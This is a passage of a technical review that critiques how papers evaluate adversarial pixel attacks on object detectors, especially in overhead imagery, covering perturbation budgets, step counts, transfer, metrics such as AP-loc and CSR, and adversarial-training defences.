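Li and colleagues claim that LGP is stronger than PGD when the changes are equally visible, and their results support this. PGD with ε = 1 lowers Oriented R-CNN's mAP to 50.7, while LGP lowers it to 4.0 with almost the same average image quality. But LGP may still exceed ε = 1 on some pixels, for example by changing a car by many levels while leaving the road beside it unchanged.

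Readers can't work out the largest possible change from the learning rate either, because the paper doesn't give the rate's unit. On the 0 to 255 scale, fifty steps of 0.1 could move a pixel by only about 5 levels. Detectors of this type usually work on pixel values divided by about 58, and on that scale the same steps would hardly limit the change.

More steps do not always make these attacks stronger. LGP lowers Oriented R-CNN's mAP to 7.6 after 10 steps and 4.0 after 50, but only to 5.2 after 150. FFA lowers it to 6.7 after 10 steps and 3.3 after 50, but only to 6.8 after 100. Both perturbations are fainter at the highest step count than at 50, so the penalty seems to have kept shrinking them after the detector had stopped detecting the objects. With fixed-budget attacks, researchers usually worry about using too few steps.

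### Detectors that only look robust

The next table gives the white-box results for the seven detectors that both papers tested. The fourth column is LGP's score as *FFA* reports it.

| Detector | Clean, LGP paper | LGP, own paper | LGP, in *FFA* | FFA | Clean, *FFA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oriented R-CNN | 83.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 84.1 |
| S²A-Net | 81.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 81.0 |
| Rotated FCOS | 78.7 | 4.9 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 77.6 |
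| Rotated RetinaNet | 74.7 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 8.5 | 78.9 |
| RoI Transformer | 86.5 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 18.0 | 87.4 |
| ReDet | 83.3 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 19.6 | 83.5 |
| Gliding Vertex | 81.3 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 21.6 | 80.9 |

RoI Transformer, ReDet and Gliding Vertex appear four to seven times as robust as Oriented R-CNN. Li and colleagues attribute this to a weak attack. When they raised the number of boxes chosen by IoU from 5 to 50 per object, RoI Transformer's mAP fell from 20.8 to 9.0. They kept 5 boxes in the main results to show that one set of parameters works on every detector. Using the same parameters throughout is a fair test of how general LGP is, but it makes the table a poor ranking of the detectors' robustness.

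FFA images computed on Oriented R-CNN lower Gliding Vertex's mAP to 14.2, compared with 21.6 for images computed on Gliding Vertex itself. Mei and colleagues' patch tables contain many similar cases.

*FFA* claims that its attack transfers better than earlier ones, and in all 42 of the paper's transfer tests, the attack lowers mAP further than LGP does. However, FFA's changes are also more visible for every source detector, and Li and colleagues found that fainter changes tend to transfer less well. Some of FFA's advantage may therefore come from larger changes.

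These transfer tests are also easier than they sound, because *FFA* lists ResNet50 as the backbone of all seven detectors, and the attack works on backbone features. Transferred attacks are least effective against ReDet, which uses a version of ResNet50 modified to handle rotation. Adversarial images computed on Oriented R-CNN leave ReDet with an mAP of 30.2 and the other five detectors with 14 to 21. This suggests FFA would transfer less well to a detector with a quite different backbone, such as Swin.

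### Planes and vehicles under a targeted attack

*FFA* also reports a targeted attack, meant to make the detector give every object a chosen wrong label. The test images come from UCAS-AOD, an overhead dataset that labels only planes and vehicles. The chosen wrong labels were ground track field, basketball court and roundabout.

Seven detectors and three wrong labels give 21 pairs of results for planes and vehicles. Vehicles have the higher AP under attack in 18 of these pairs, although their clean AP is lower for every detector. On Gliding Vertex, for example, the ground-track-field attack lowers the AP for planes from 90.5 to 13.1 and the AP for vehicles from 82.3 to 18.3.

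Size may be part of the explanation, since vehicles are usually smaller than planes. A car has fewer pixels for an attacker to alter, and it may be hard to fit the features of a running track into so few. But planes and vehicles also differ in shape and surroundings, and the results are not split by size within either class. The results also don't support the idea that small objects always disappear first.

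### The best of a hundred weights

Dai attacked YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 with a budget of 6 and ten steps of size 1. The main baseline is I-FGSM, which repeats FGSM in small steps and resembles PGD without a random start. ADM adds a loss term, weighted by μ, that stretches the long side of each predicted box and shrinks the short side.

These are the results on DIOR:

| Detector | Clean mAP | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with ADM | PGD | PGD with ADM |
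|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 71.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| YOLOv5m | 73.1 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| YOLOv5l | 73.9 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

ADM lowers the score in every row, but Dai's method of choosing μ makes this almost inevitable. On NWPU VHR-10, Dai tried values from 0 to 9.9 in steps of 0.1 on the final test images and kept the best one. At μ = 0 the attack is plain I-FGSM or PGD, so the best value could not do worse than the baseline. The chosen values also differ between the DIOR models, so Dai probably tuned them the same way.

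The paper's headline result, a 74% reduction in YOLOv4's remaining mAP on NWPU VHR-10, is also overstated. It compares ADM's mAP of 0.80 with 3.08 for I-FGSM, but plain I-FGSM reached 2.36 in the same study with different weights for the other loss terms. Against that baseline, the reduction is 66%.

Tuning an attack on the test images does not invalidate the measurement of the detector, because the lowest score is still an upper bound on its worst-case mAP. The DIOR results therefore show that YOLOv4's worst-case mAP at ε = 6 is at most 1.9. They are much weaker evidence that ADM would beat I-FGSM on new images.

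Dai also reports AP by class on NWPU VHR-10, where adding ADM to PGD lowers mAP from 4.5 to 2.2 but raises the AP for vehicles from 0.3 to 8.8. Dai attributes this to crowded car parks, where a distorted box often lands on a neighbouring car and counts as a correct detection of that car. The mean over ten classes therefore does not show that adding ADM makes PGD worse at hiding cars.

### Transfer within one family

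Dai and colleagues first measured how well plain I-FGSM transfers between YOLO models. They report the relative loss of mAP:

loss = 1 − (attacked mAP) / (clean mAP)

With a budget of 20, the loss was close to 99% when the attack used the target model's own gradients and below 25% when it used another model's. These models would look defenceless if a paper reported only the first figure, and fairly safe if it reported only the second.

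AdvYOLO runs three kinds of convolutional block in parallel, taken from YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11. Attacks computed on it cause an average loss of 67.5% on NWPU VHR-10 and 90.7% on HRSC2016. The seven tested detectors had clean scores above 87%. If those scores are mAP at the same IoU thresholds, the 67.5% loss leaves an mAP of roughly 28 to 32, far above the scores in the white-box papers.

The average loss with AdvYOLO is within one point of what attacks on three models together achieve, which is good evidence that one combined network can replace several separate ones. However, five of the seven tested detectors are versions of YOLOv5, YOLOv8 or YOLOv11, so AdvYOLO contains the same kind of block as most of its targets. We can therefore infer little from these results about an attacker who does not know that the target is a YOLO model.

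The loss also depends strongly on the budget. On NWPU VHR-10 it averages 37.8% at ε = 10, 67.7% at 20 and 82.4% at 30. Reaching ε = 30 requires different step settings from the rest of the study, because 25 steps of size 1 can move a pixel by at most 25. The paper doesn't specify what changed, so some of the increase at ε = 30 may come from the step settings.

### What the DIOR defence would have to show

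Ci and colleagues use adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacked images as well as, or instead of, clean ones. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part attacks the current detector, and the outer part trains the detector to withstand the attack. Ci and colleagues compute attacks that raise the detector's class, box and confidence losses together, and they add a class-aware term meant to stop some classes from becoming much less robust than others.

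The abstract claims "substantial improvements" in mAP under PGD, resistance to white-box and black-box attacks, and high accuracy on clean images. It gives no numbers and doesn't specify whether the PGD attack used in testing is stronger than the one used in training, or different from it. If both attacks use the same loss, perturbation budget and step count, a high score shows mainly that the detector resists that one attack.

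The LGP paper shows how much the choice of attack can matter at a fixed budget. With ε = 8, PGD reduces the mAP of undefended Oriented R-CNN to 14.3 when it attacks the class scores and to 10.0 when it attacks the box positions. DAG, an older attack that pushes many candidate boxes towards wrong labels, reduces it to 4.5. A defence that scores well against PGD might therefore do much worse against DAG.

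Describing clean accuracy as "high" also doesn't show how much accuracy a defence sacrifices. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2024) write in *Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images* that adversarial training for overhead detectors tends to improve robustness but reduce accuracy. A detector whose clean mAP on DIOR fell from 73 to 68 could still be called accurate, but an operator who rarely faces attacks would have the five-point loss in everyday use.

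The abstract also gives no results by class or object size. A class-aware loss might well improve detection of ships and vehicles, which are often small, but confirming this would require their clean and attacked AP. The abstract supports only the claim that the method improved PGD scores on DIOR under some setting.

### Two scores 0.7 points apart

The two results that look most comparable are the white-box scores for Oriented R-CNN, 4.0 under LGP and 3.3 under FFA. Both papers use DOTA, rotated boxes, a ResNet50 backbone, an IoU threshold of 0.5, 50 steps and a learning rate of 0.1. These are the differences:

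| Setting | LGP | FFA | Likely effect on FFA's score, compared with LGP's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | whole validation set | 1,500 tiles selected from over 5,000 | cannot be judged |
| Tile size | not stated | 1024×1024 | cannot be judged |
| Clean mAP | 83.3 | 84.1 | slightly higher |
| Visibility of the change (IW-SSIM, lower is fainter) | 0.22 | 0.85 | lower |
| Pixels the attack may change | all, at a higher cost in the background | only those on detected objects | higher |
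| Objects attacked | all labelled objects | detections with a confidence above 0.75 | cannot be judged |
| Optimiser | Adamax | not stated | cannot be judged |
| Attack loss | predicted boxes and classes | backbone features, boxes and classes | lower, according to *FFA* |
| Training images and AP rule | not stated | not stated | cannot be judged |

At least two of these differences could change the score by far more than 0.7 points, and in opposite directions. When Li and colleagues restricted LGP to the pixels on objects, Oriented R-CNN's mAP rose from 4.0 to 19.0. Its mAP fell from 50.7 to 10.0 when they increased PGD's budget from 1 to 8.

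It is also unclear how much the backbone features contribute to FFA's low mAP. A loss on these features alone leaves an mAP of 11.2, well above LGP's 4.0. Adding the prediction loss lowers it to 8.9, and adding the penalty for visible changes lowers it to 3.3. This last drop is unexpected, because a penalty should make the attack harder. The versions without the penalty were probably poorly optimised, so they are weak evidence of what each part of the loss adds.

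*FFA*'s own comparison with LGP is inconclusive. Five of its seven LGP scores are identical to those in the LGP paper, although the test images and clean scores differ. The time per image for Oriented R-CNN, 6.12 seconds, is also identical, although the two papers used different graphics cards. *FFA* probably copied these figures instead of running LGP on its own tiles. For Rotated FCOS, FFA's score of 9.2 beats the 10.3 that *FFA* reports for LGP, but not the 4.9 in the LGP paper.

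Both papers may also have tested on images the detectors had seen in training. Oriented R-CNN scored 75.7 on DOTA's test images in the study by He and colleagues, but 83.3 on the validation images in the LGP paper. The other four detectors that both studies tested also scored six to ten points higher on the validation images. Developers often train on both DOTA's training and validation images before submitting test-set results, which would explain the gap. We don't know how this affects the scores under attack.

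The choice of AP rule affects very low scores more than high ones. The 2007 rule uses 11 recall values, starting at zero, so if the most confident box in a class is correct, it adds 1/11, or 9.1 points, to that class's AP, even if the detector misses every other object. Under COCO's rule, which uses 101 values, the same box would add about 1 point. Averaged over DOTA's 15 classes, a single correct box can add 0.6 points to mAP under the 2007 rule, nearly the whole difference between LGP and FFA.

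The 0.7-point gap is therefore not evidence that FFA is the stronger attack. Testing that would require running both attacks on the same tiles, with their penalties adjusted so that the changes are equally visible. In both papers, faint changes reduce Oriented R-CNN's mAP to about 4 or lower on the images each paper used.

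## A common benchmark for pixel attacks

Nobody has run LGP and FFA on the same tiles under the same rules. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for four other pixel attacks. The group works at CEA, a French state research body, with support from a European Defence Fund project. The paper's lessons about method apply to overhead detectors, but its scores do not, because the test images are everyday photographs from VOC2007, the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC.

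The benchmark covers seven detectors, all trained on COCO, and counts a box as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Two of the attacks, CAA and EBAD, try to make the detector misclassify objects. OSFD distorts the features inside the network and causes errors of every kind. PhantomSponges adds one fixed pattern to every image, which creates false boxes and slows the detector down.

### One symbol, several limits

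Winter and colleagues found that the meaning of the budget ε varies between papers, so two attacks with the same ε may not have the same limit. In EBAD, ε limits the total change to any pixel value. In CAA, it limits only the change at each step, so the total can grow much larger. OSFD with ε = 5 changes some values by 7. In PhantomSponges, ε controls the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

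The table shows the largest change to any pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, averaged over the test images. The last column is LPIPS, a measure of how visible the change is (higher means more visible).

| Attack | ε | What ε controls | Largest change | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | total change | 10 | 0.11 |
| EBAD | 30 | total change | 30 | 0.40 |
| CAA | 10 | change per step | 44 | 0.13 |
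| CAA | 30 | change per step | 56 | 0.31 |
| OSFD, computed on YOLOv3 | 5 | unclear | 7 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges | 70 | L2 distance | 90 | 0.23 |

A paper that compared EBAD and CAA "at ε = 10" would be comparing a maximum change of 10 with one of 44. Readers of overhead papers also need to check how each paper defines ε before comparing budgets.

### Other code and other image sizes

The same attack on the same detector can give very different scores. Winter and colleagues report that TOG, a family of pixel attacks from 2020, leaves YOLOv3 with an mAP of 1.88 in the attack's own code and 59.47 in another implementation. Two versions of "YOLOv3" can differ in their weights, their input size and how they scale and pad images. If the weights differ, the second figure is a transfer score, although a table would list both figures under the same detector's name.

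Image size matters about as much. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called AFOG. Under this attack, the transformer-based detector DETR has an mAP of 13.23 when the image is kept at the size used for the attack. Resizing the attacked image to its original dimensions raises the mAP to 66.56.

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, had already measured this effect for TOG and two older attacks, RAP and DAG. They attacked Faster R-CNN at 600×600 pixels and then resized the altered images. These are the mAP scores:

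| Image size | Clean | TOG | RAP | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300×300 | 65.3 | 50.2 | 58.5 | 62.9 |
| 500×500 | 68.0 | 15.1 | 57.0 | 46.6 |
| 600×600 (attacked size) | 67.4 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 800×800 | 67.8 | 3.9 | 50.1 | 13.8 |

At 600×600, DAG, RAP and TOG look about equally strong. When the image is shrunk to half the width, DAG has almost no effect. RAP loses most of its effect even when the image is enlarged. Both make much fainter changes than TOG, which may be why resizing undoes them more easily. Resizing can weaken TOG too. On YOLOv3, shrinking the image from 416 to 352 pixels raised the mAP from 0.56 to 25.26.

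Overhead images go through more of this processing than most photographs. An operator cuts the frame into tiles, and an attacker who alters the whole frame may not know where the borders will fall. Detectors analyse each tile on a coarse grid, so moving the tile's edge by a few pixels can change how the attack pattern lines up with the grid. Some operators also rescale images to a common ground distance per pixel, which recalculates every pixel value. If an image is reduced to half its width and height, a car that covered 12 pixels covers only 3, and hardly any of a pattern on it survives.

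A high score after resizing is not evidence that a detector is robust, because an attacker can simulate random resizing and shifts while computing the pixel changes, just as patch designers simulate lighting and viewing angles. Testers should therefore report the image size and tile borders used to compute the attack and those used to score the detector.

### Lost objects and misnamed ones

mAP falls both when an attack hides a car and when it makes the detector call the car a boat. Winter and colleagues use two more scores to tell these cases apart. The first, AP-loc, is AP with all classes merged into one, so the label on a box does not matter. The second is the classification success ratio (CSR):

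CSR = (true objects found and correctly named) / (all true objects)

If several boxes fit the same object, the label of the most confident one counts.

Suppose a detector finds and correctly names all 100 objects in a set of images and draws no false boxes. Three attacks would then change its scores as follows:

| Effect of the attack | AP-loc | CSR | Found under any label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides 40 objects | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
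| Misnames 40 objects | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Adds 100 false boxes that outrank all correct ones | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row shows that missed objects also lower CSR, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of failures to locate objects. AP-loc is ambiguous too, since it falls both when the detector misses objects and when it ranks false boxes above correct ones. Publishing the share of objects found under any label, as in the last column, would remove the ambiguity.

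The scores for Faster R-CNN show why the extra detail is useful:

| Attack | mAP | AP-loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 82.7 | 89.8 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 3.4 | 33.3 | 17.3 |
| OSFD, computed on Faster R-CNN | 3.4 | 2.1 | 24.3 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 26.1 | 66.1 | 51.2 |
| PhantomSponges | 65.7 | 73.3 | 80.8 |

CAA and OSFD leave the same mAP but cause different errors. Under CAA, the detector still finds a fair number of objects but mislabels most of them. Under OSFD, it still finds and correctly names 24% of the objects, but AP-loc is close to zero because wrong boxes far outnumber the correct ones. An AP-loc of 2.1 spread over a recall of at least 24% means an average precision of at most 9% over that range, or about ten false or duplicate boxes for every correct one.

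Winter and colleagues also give relative drops in AP-loc and CSR for all seven detectors. However, the rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical, even in their clean scores, so neither row is safe to use.

Unlike mAP, both scores give every object equal weight. If a detector found and correctly classified 60% of the small vehicles in DOTA's latest version and an attack hid them all, CSR would fall by about 41 points and mAP by at most about 3. But CSR would hardly change if an attack hid a rare class such as helicopters.

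### Measuring what a person would see

The largest change to a pixel value is a poor measure of how much an image's appearance has changed. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes the original and the altered image through a network trained to classify photographs, and measures the distance between the two sets of internal features. Identical images score 0. Winter and colleagues chose it because earlier research had found that such distances match human judgements better than older measures.

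Their clearest example is OSFD, which has the smallest maximum change of the four attacks (7) but an LPIPS of 0.20, nearly twice that of EBAD at ε = 10.

Part of that figure probably does not come from the attack. OSFD resizes images, and Winter and colleagues scaled them back before computing LPIPS and the L2 distance. A typical VOC2007 photograph has 500×375 pixels with three colour values each, or 562,500 values. If OSFD changed every value by 7, the L2 distance would be 7 × √562,500 = 5,250, but the reported average is 8,256. The excess most likely comes from blur introduced by resizing, which also affects LPIPS.

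Winter and colleagues found changes hard to see below an LPIPS of 0.2 and clearly visible above 0.3. They call this a purely empirical observation and did not run a study with viewers. The score also varies a lot between images. For CAA at ε = 30, the mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so the same setting produces both faint and obvious changes.

I trust these thresholds even less for overhead images. LPIPS averages over the whole image, and a 1024×1024 tile has over a million pixels, so a change confined to a few cars of 12 pixels each would hardly affect the score. An analyst who zoomed in on those cars might still notice it.

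The benchmark measures how visible each attack is but does not equalise visibility between attacks. This does not matter when comparing OSFD with EBAD at ε = 30, because OSFD is both less visible and more harmful. On Faster R-CNN, however, CAA lowers mAP by 89.0% with an LPIPS of 0.13, while OSFD lowers it by 95.7% with an LPIPS of 0.17. OSFD might lower mAP more than CAA because it changes the image more visibly.

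Careful matching takes a lot of computing time. On the group's graphics card, EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84. At OSFD's speed, attacking the 1,200 tiles of one Gaofen-2 frame would take almost 15 hours, even if a large tile took no longer than a small photograph. Researchers therefore have good reason to attack only a sample of tiles, but they need to publish which ones they chose.

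### Five success rates for one tile

Winter and colleagues do not use attack success rates, because the definition varies from paper to paper to suit the attack. Chow and colleagues, for example, use three definitions. For a vanishing attack, they count the objects detected in the clean image that no box covers in the attacked one. For a mislabelling attack, they count the detected objects that receive the label the attacker chose. For a fabrication attack, they count the images in which the detector draws more boxes than it did in the clean version. They also report a misdetection rate, in which any wrong label counts.

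EBAD selected one object per image and counted the attack as successful if that object received the chosen label with an IoU above 0.3.

Suppose a tile contains 200 cars and the detector finds 150 of them before the attack. Under attack, it draws no box around 60 of these 150, gives 30 the attacker's chosen label of "ship", gives 15 some other wrong label, and still gets 45 right. It also draws 100 false boxes on empty ground.

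| What counts as success | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A detected car loses its box | 60 / 150 | 40% |
| A detected car becomes a "ship" | 30 / 150 | 20% |
| A detected car gets any wrong label | 45 / 150 | 30% |
| The image has more boxes than before | 190 boxes against 150 | 100% |
| One selected car becomes a "ship" | depends on the car | 0% or 100% |

The fabrication rate is especially unsuited to crowded overhead tiles, because a single extra box among hundreds makes the attack a success. But if the attack had added 50 false boxes instead of 100, the total would have been 140, and the attack would have counted as a failure under the same definition.

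An attack's success rate also depends on whether it must produce a chosen label or just any wrong one. When Chow and colleagues targeted the label that the detector scored as least likely, fewer than 80% of the objects received that label, but nearly all were mislabeled.

The IoU threshold also matters more for small objects. At 0.81 metres per pixel, a box shifted one pixel sideways from a car has an IoU of about 0.38 with it, so the car counts as found at a threshold of 0.3 but as lost at 0.5. The looser threshold lowers the success rate of a vanishing attack and raises that of a mislabelling attack. Chow and colleagues count only objects found in the clean image, so their rates have the same weakness as Mei and colleagues' digital patch scores for comparing detectors.

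### Drops in percent and in points

Winter and colleagues report most results for undefended detectors as relative drops in mAP, as Dai and colleagues do for AdvYOLO. The next table converts two of their columns for YOLOv3 and YOLOX, a newer detector in the same family:

| Attack | Detector | Clean mAP | Relative drop | Drop in points | mAP left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSFD, computed on Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 70.4% | 53.4 | 22.4 |
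| OSFD, computed on Faster R-CNN | YOLOX | 87.5 | 70.2% | 61.4 | 26.1 |
| PhantomSponges | YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 16.0% | 12.1 | 63.7 |
| PhantomSponges | YOLOX | 87.5 | 19.1% | 16.7 | 70.8 |

Under OSFD, YOLOv3 and YOLOX have the same relative drop in mAP. YOLOv3 loses fewer points, but YOLOX has a higher mAP under attack. Under PhantomSponges, YOLOX has the largest relative drop of all seven detectors, yet only two of the others have a higher mAP under attack. An operator choosing between YOLOv3 and YOLOX would want YOLOX in both cases.

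As with rPC, the remaining score is the safer figure for comparing detectors. Readers can calculate it from a relative drop only if the paper also gives the clean score.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest a measure called effective robustness, which shows whether a detector resists attack better than its clean accuracy would predict. The tester fits a curve that predicts attacked scores from clean scores across many detectors, then subtracts the predicted attacked score from the actual one. If detectors with a clean mAP of 80 typically keep 20 under attack, one that keeps 26 has an effective robustness of 6. With only seven detectors, as in this benchmark, the curve would be too uncertain to be much use. Nguyen and colleagues also define "relative robustness", which, despite its name, is the difference in points between two detectors' attacked scores.

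### DINO and the missing direct attack

Most attacks in the benchmark barely harm DINO, a modern transformer-based detector. The table gives relative drops in mAP for five detectors. Every figure is for a transferred attack except the 99.4% drop, for which Winter and colleagues attacked Mask R-CNN directly.

| Detector | Backbone | CAA, ε = 30 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
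|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet50 | 41.2% | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| DETR | ResNet50 | 54.7% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 10.6% | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 15.8% | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 3.8% | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors. In their text, they cite a 27.3% drop for DINO under OSFD, but the drop reaches 40.2% when the attack is generated using Mask R-CNN, which has a smaller backbone from the same family as DINO's.

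The transformer architecture does not explain the rest of the table very well. DETR is transformer-based and loses about 90% of its mAP under OSFD. Mask R-CNN has a transformer backbone and does no better than the convolutional YOLOX. The finding may be specific to DINO, or it may apply to large and accurate detectors in general.

DINO also faced only transferred attacks, which Winter and colleagues acknowledge as a partial reason for its high scores. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, supply the direct test. They attacked DINO with the same type of backbone on COCO, using a budget of 8 and ten steps. Their scores average AP over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95:

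| Change to the image | DINO's mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 56.8 |
| Random change of the same size | 56.2 |
| Attacks transferred from other models | 42.3 to 50.7 |
| AFOG, computed on DINO | 7.3 |
| Attack by Jayasundara and colleagues, computed on DINO | 1.4 |

The transferred attacks did far less harm than the direct ones, despite having twice the budget. Jayasundara and colleagues took those scores, and the one for AFOG, from Yahn and colleagues. The mAP of 1.4 for their own attack comes from the strongest of its four versions, and the weakest left an mAP of 9.2. DINO's worst-case mAP at this budget is therefore at most 1.4.

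DINO does not always resist transferred attacks either. Adversarial images computed on a DETR with a ResNet50 backbone lowered the mAP of a DINO with the same backbone from 49.2 to 12.2. A detector may score high under transferred attacks only because the source models were too different from it, so a high score cannot establish that it is robust.

### Trained detectors and old attack images

The same doubt applies to the benchmark's results on defence. Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on attacked photographs and measured its mAP:

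| Further training | Clean | EBAD, ε = 10 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean photographs | 75.8 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD at ε = 50 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

They recommend training on a mixture of attacks with different aims. Training on the mixture in the last row scores half a point lower on clean images than training on OSFD alone, but 11 points higher under the strongest version of EBAD.

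But some of these detectors score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. After training on EBAD, for example, YOLOv3 has an mAP of 70.0 under EBAD at ε = 10 and 68.7 with no attack. An attack computed on the trained detector should not improve its score, so Winter and colleagues probably computed the attacked test images once, on the original YOLOv3, and reused them for every trained version.

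That would also help explain why further training on clean photographs more than doubles mAP under the weaker EBAD attack. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to training images that better match the test set, but any further training also moves the weights away from the ones the attack targeted. They would need to recompute the attacks on each trained detector to separate these explanations and find out how much protection the mixture really gives.

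## DetecBench and the strength of an attack

An attack computed directly on a detector bounds the detector's worst-case performance more tightly than transferred or reused images do, but only if the attack is strong. The largest collection of direct attacks on detectors is in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), from a group at the University of Mannheim and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. DetecBench, its detection half, contains 4,087 evaluations of 61 detectors, almost all on everyday photographs from COCO. The other half covers 76 semantic segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel.

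The group attacked the detectors with FGSM, PGD and BIM (also called I-FGSM). None of the images are overhead, but the same questions about attack strength apply to any detector.

### A score that names its attack

DetecBench's attack score is called the reliability measure (ReM). It is the detector's mAP under BIM or PGD, whichever is lower. The settings are part of its name:

ℓ∞-ReM⁸₂₀

The ℓ∞ means the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. The upper number is the budget, here ε = 8/255 for pixel values from 0 to 1, or 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The lower number is the step count. An attack that limits the total L2 distance would have ℓ₂ at the front instead.

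Including the budget and step count in the name is a good habit, because anyone who quotes the score by name also reports both. But the name leaves out the step size and the loss that the attack increases, and both can change the result greatly.

### Whether the steps can use the budget

If an attack starts from the clean image and takes T steps of size α, no pixel value can move further than T × α. The attack can only use its full budget if

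T × α ≥ ε

With ε = 8/255 and α = 1/255, five steps change a pixel value by at most 5/255. The score would still be called ℓ∞-ReM⁸₅, although the attack could use at most five eighths of the budget.

PGD's random start places some pixel values close to the edge of the budget. A value that starts at one edge may have to cross the whole permitted range to reach the other, so a safer condition is T × α ≥ 2ε. In the example above, that takes 16 steps.

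DetecBench uses a step size of 0.01, which is 2.55 on the 0 to 255 scale. A pixel value can reach the edge of the budget in four steps and move from one edge to the other in seven, so 20 steps are more than enough by this test.

The units of the group's ℓ₂ attacks on segmentation models also need checking. The group gives a budget of 64 and a step size of 0.1. If both were on the same scale and each step had a length of 0.1, 20 steps would cover a distance of 2 and leave 97% of the budget unused. The budget is most likely 64/255.

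Satisfying the first condition exactly is not enough. *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which proposes a defence for detectors, sets the step size to ε/k for an attack of k steps. From a clean start, a pixel value then changes by the full ε only if every step goes in the same direction. The paper also averages AP over attacks of 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps. If those four scores were 40, 30, 26 and 22, the average would be 29.5, but the worst-case AP would be at most 22, the score under the 10-step attack.

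### What more steps add

A convergence curve plots a detector's score against the number of attack steps. If the score is still falling at the last step, the attack was stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves. The Mannheim group plotted mAP from 0 to 20 steps and found that DetecBench's attacks seem to level off after about 10.

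The difference between one attack step and ten can be very large. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) attacked four versions of DETR on COCO, using a ResNet50 or ResNet101 backbone with or without DC5, a change that keeps finer detail in the backbone's last stage. The table gives AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale, assuming that the paper's FGSM values are fractions of the pixel range.

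| Backbone | Clean | FGSM, ε ≈ 8 | FGSM, ε ≈ 13 | PGD, 10 steps, ε = 10 | Attack on DETR's own losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 42.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| ResNet50-DC5 | 43.3 | 34.1 | 30.9 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| ResNet101 | 43.5 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| ResNet101-DC5 | 44.9 | 35.4 | 32.2 | 6.3 | 3.4 |

PGD's budget lies between the two FGSM budgets, so the extra steps explain most of the gap between about 30 and about 7.

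The four detectors also rank in almost the same order under FGSM as on clean images. DetecBench shows the same pattern on a larger scale. For most of its detectors, the score under FGSM correlates strongly with the clean score, but under the 20-step attacks the correlation is weak at best. A researcher who ran only FGSM would conclude that accurate detectors are robust, even though the FGSM scores mostly reflect accuracy on clean images.

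A flat curve shows that more steps of the same attack from the same start will not help much, but a more harmful change may still exist elsewhere within the budget. Testers can look for one with restarts, running the attack from several random points and keeping the most damaging result. If one run has a 30% chance of finding a change that hides a particular car, ten independent runs have a 97% chance. DetecBench's lower-of-two rule is a weak substitute for restarts, because BIM and PGD differ only in PGD's random start. Carlini and colleagues use this pair as their example of nearly identical attacks that add little when combined.

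### One detector, several losses

The result of an attack also depends on which part of the detector's loss it raises. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, measured how much this matters. They trained three detectors to resist attacks and ran PGD on each with ε = 4, 20 steps and a step size of ε/4. They changed only the loss. These are the AP50 scores on COCO:

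| Detector | Class loss | Box loss | Both, weighted by class frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| FCOS | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
| DN-DETR | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |

A study that attacked only the box loss would have reported scores of 40 or more for detectors whose worst-case scores are below 28. Attacking both losses together is not always stronger than attacking the class loss alone, and for Faster R-CNN it is clearly weaker.

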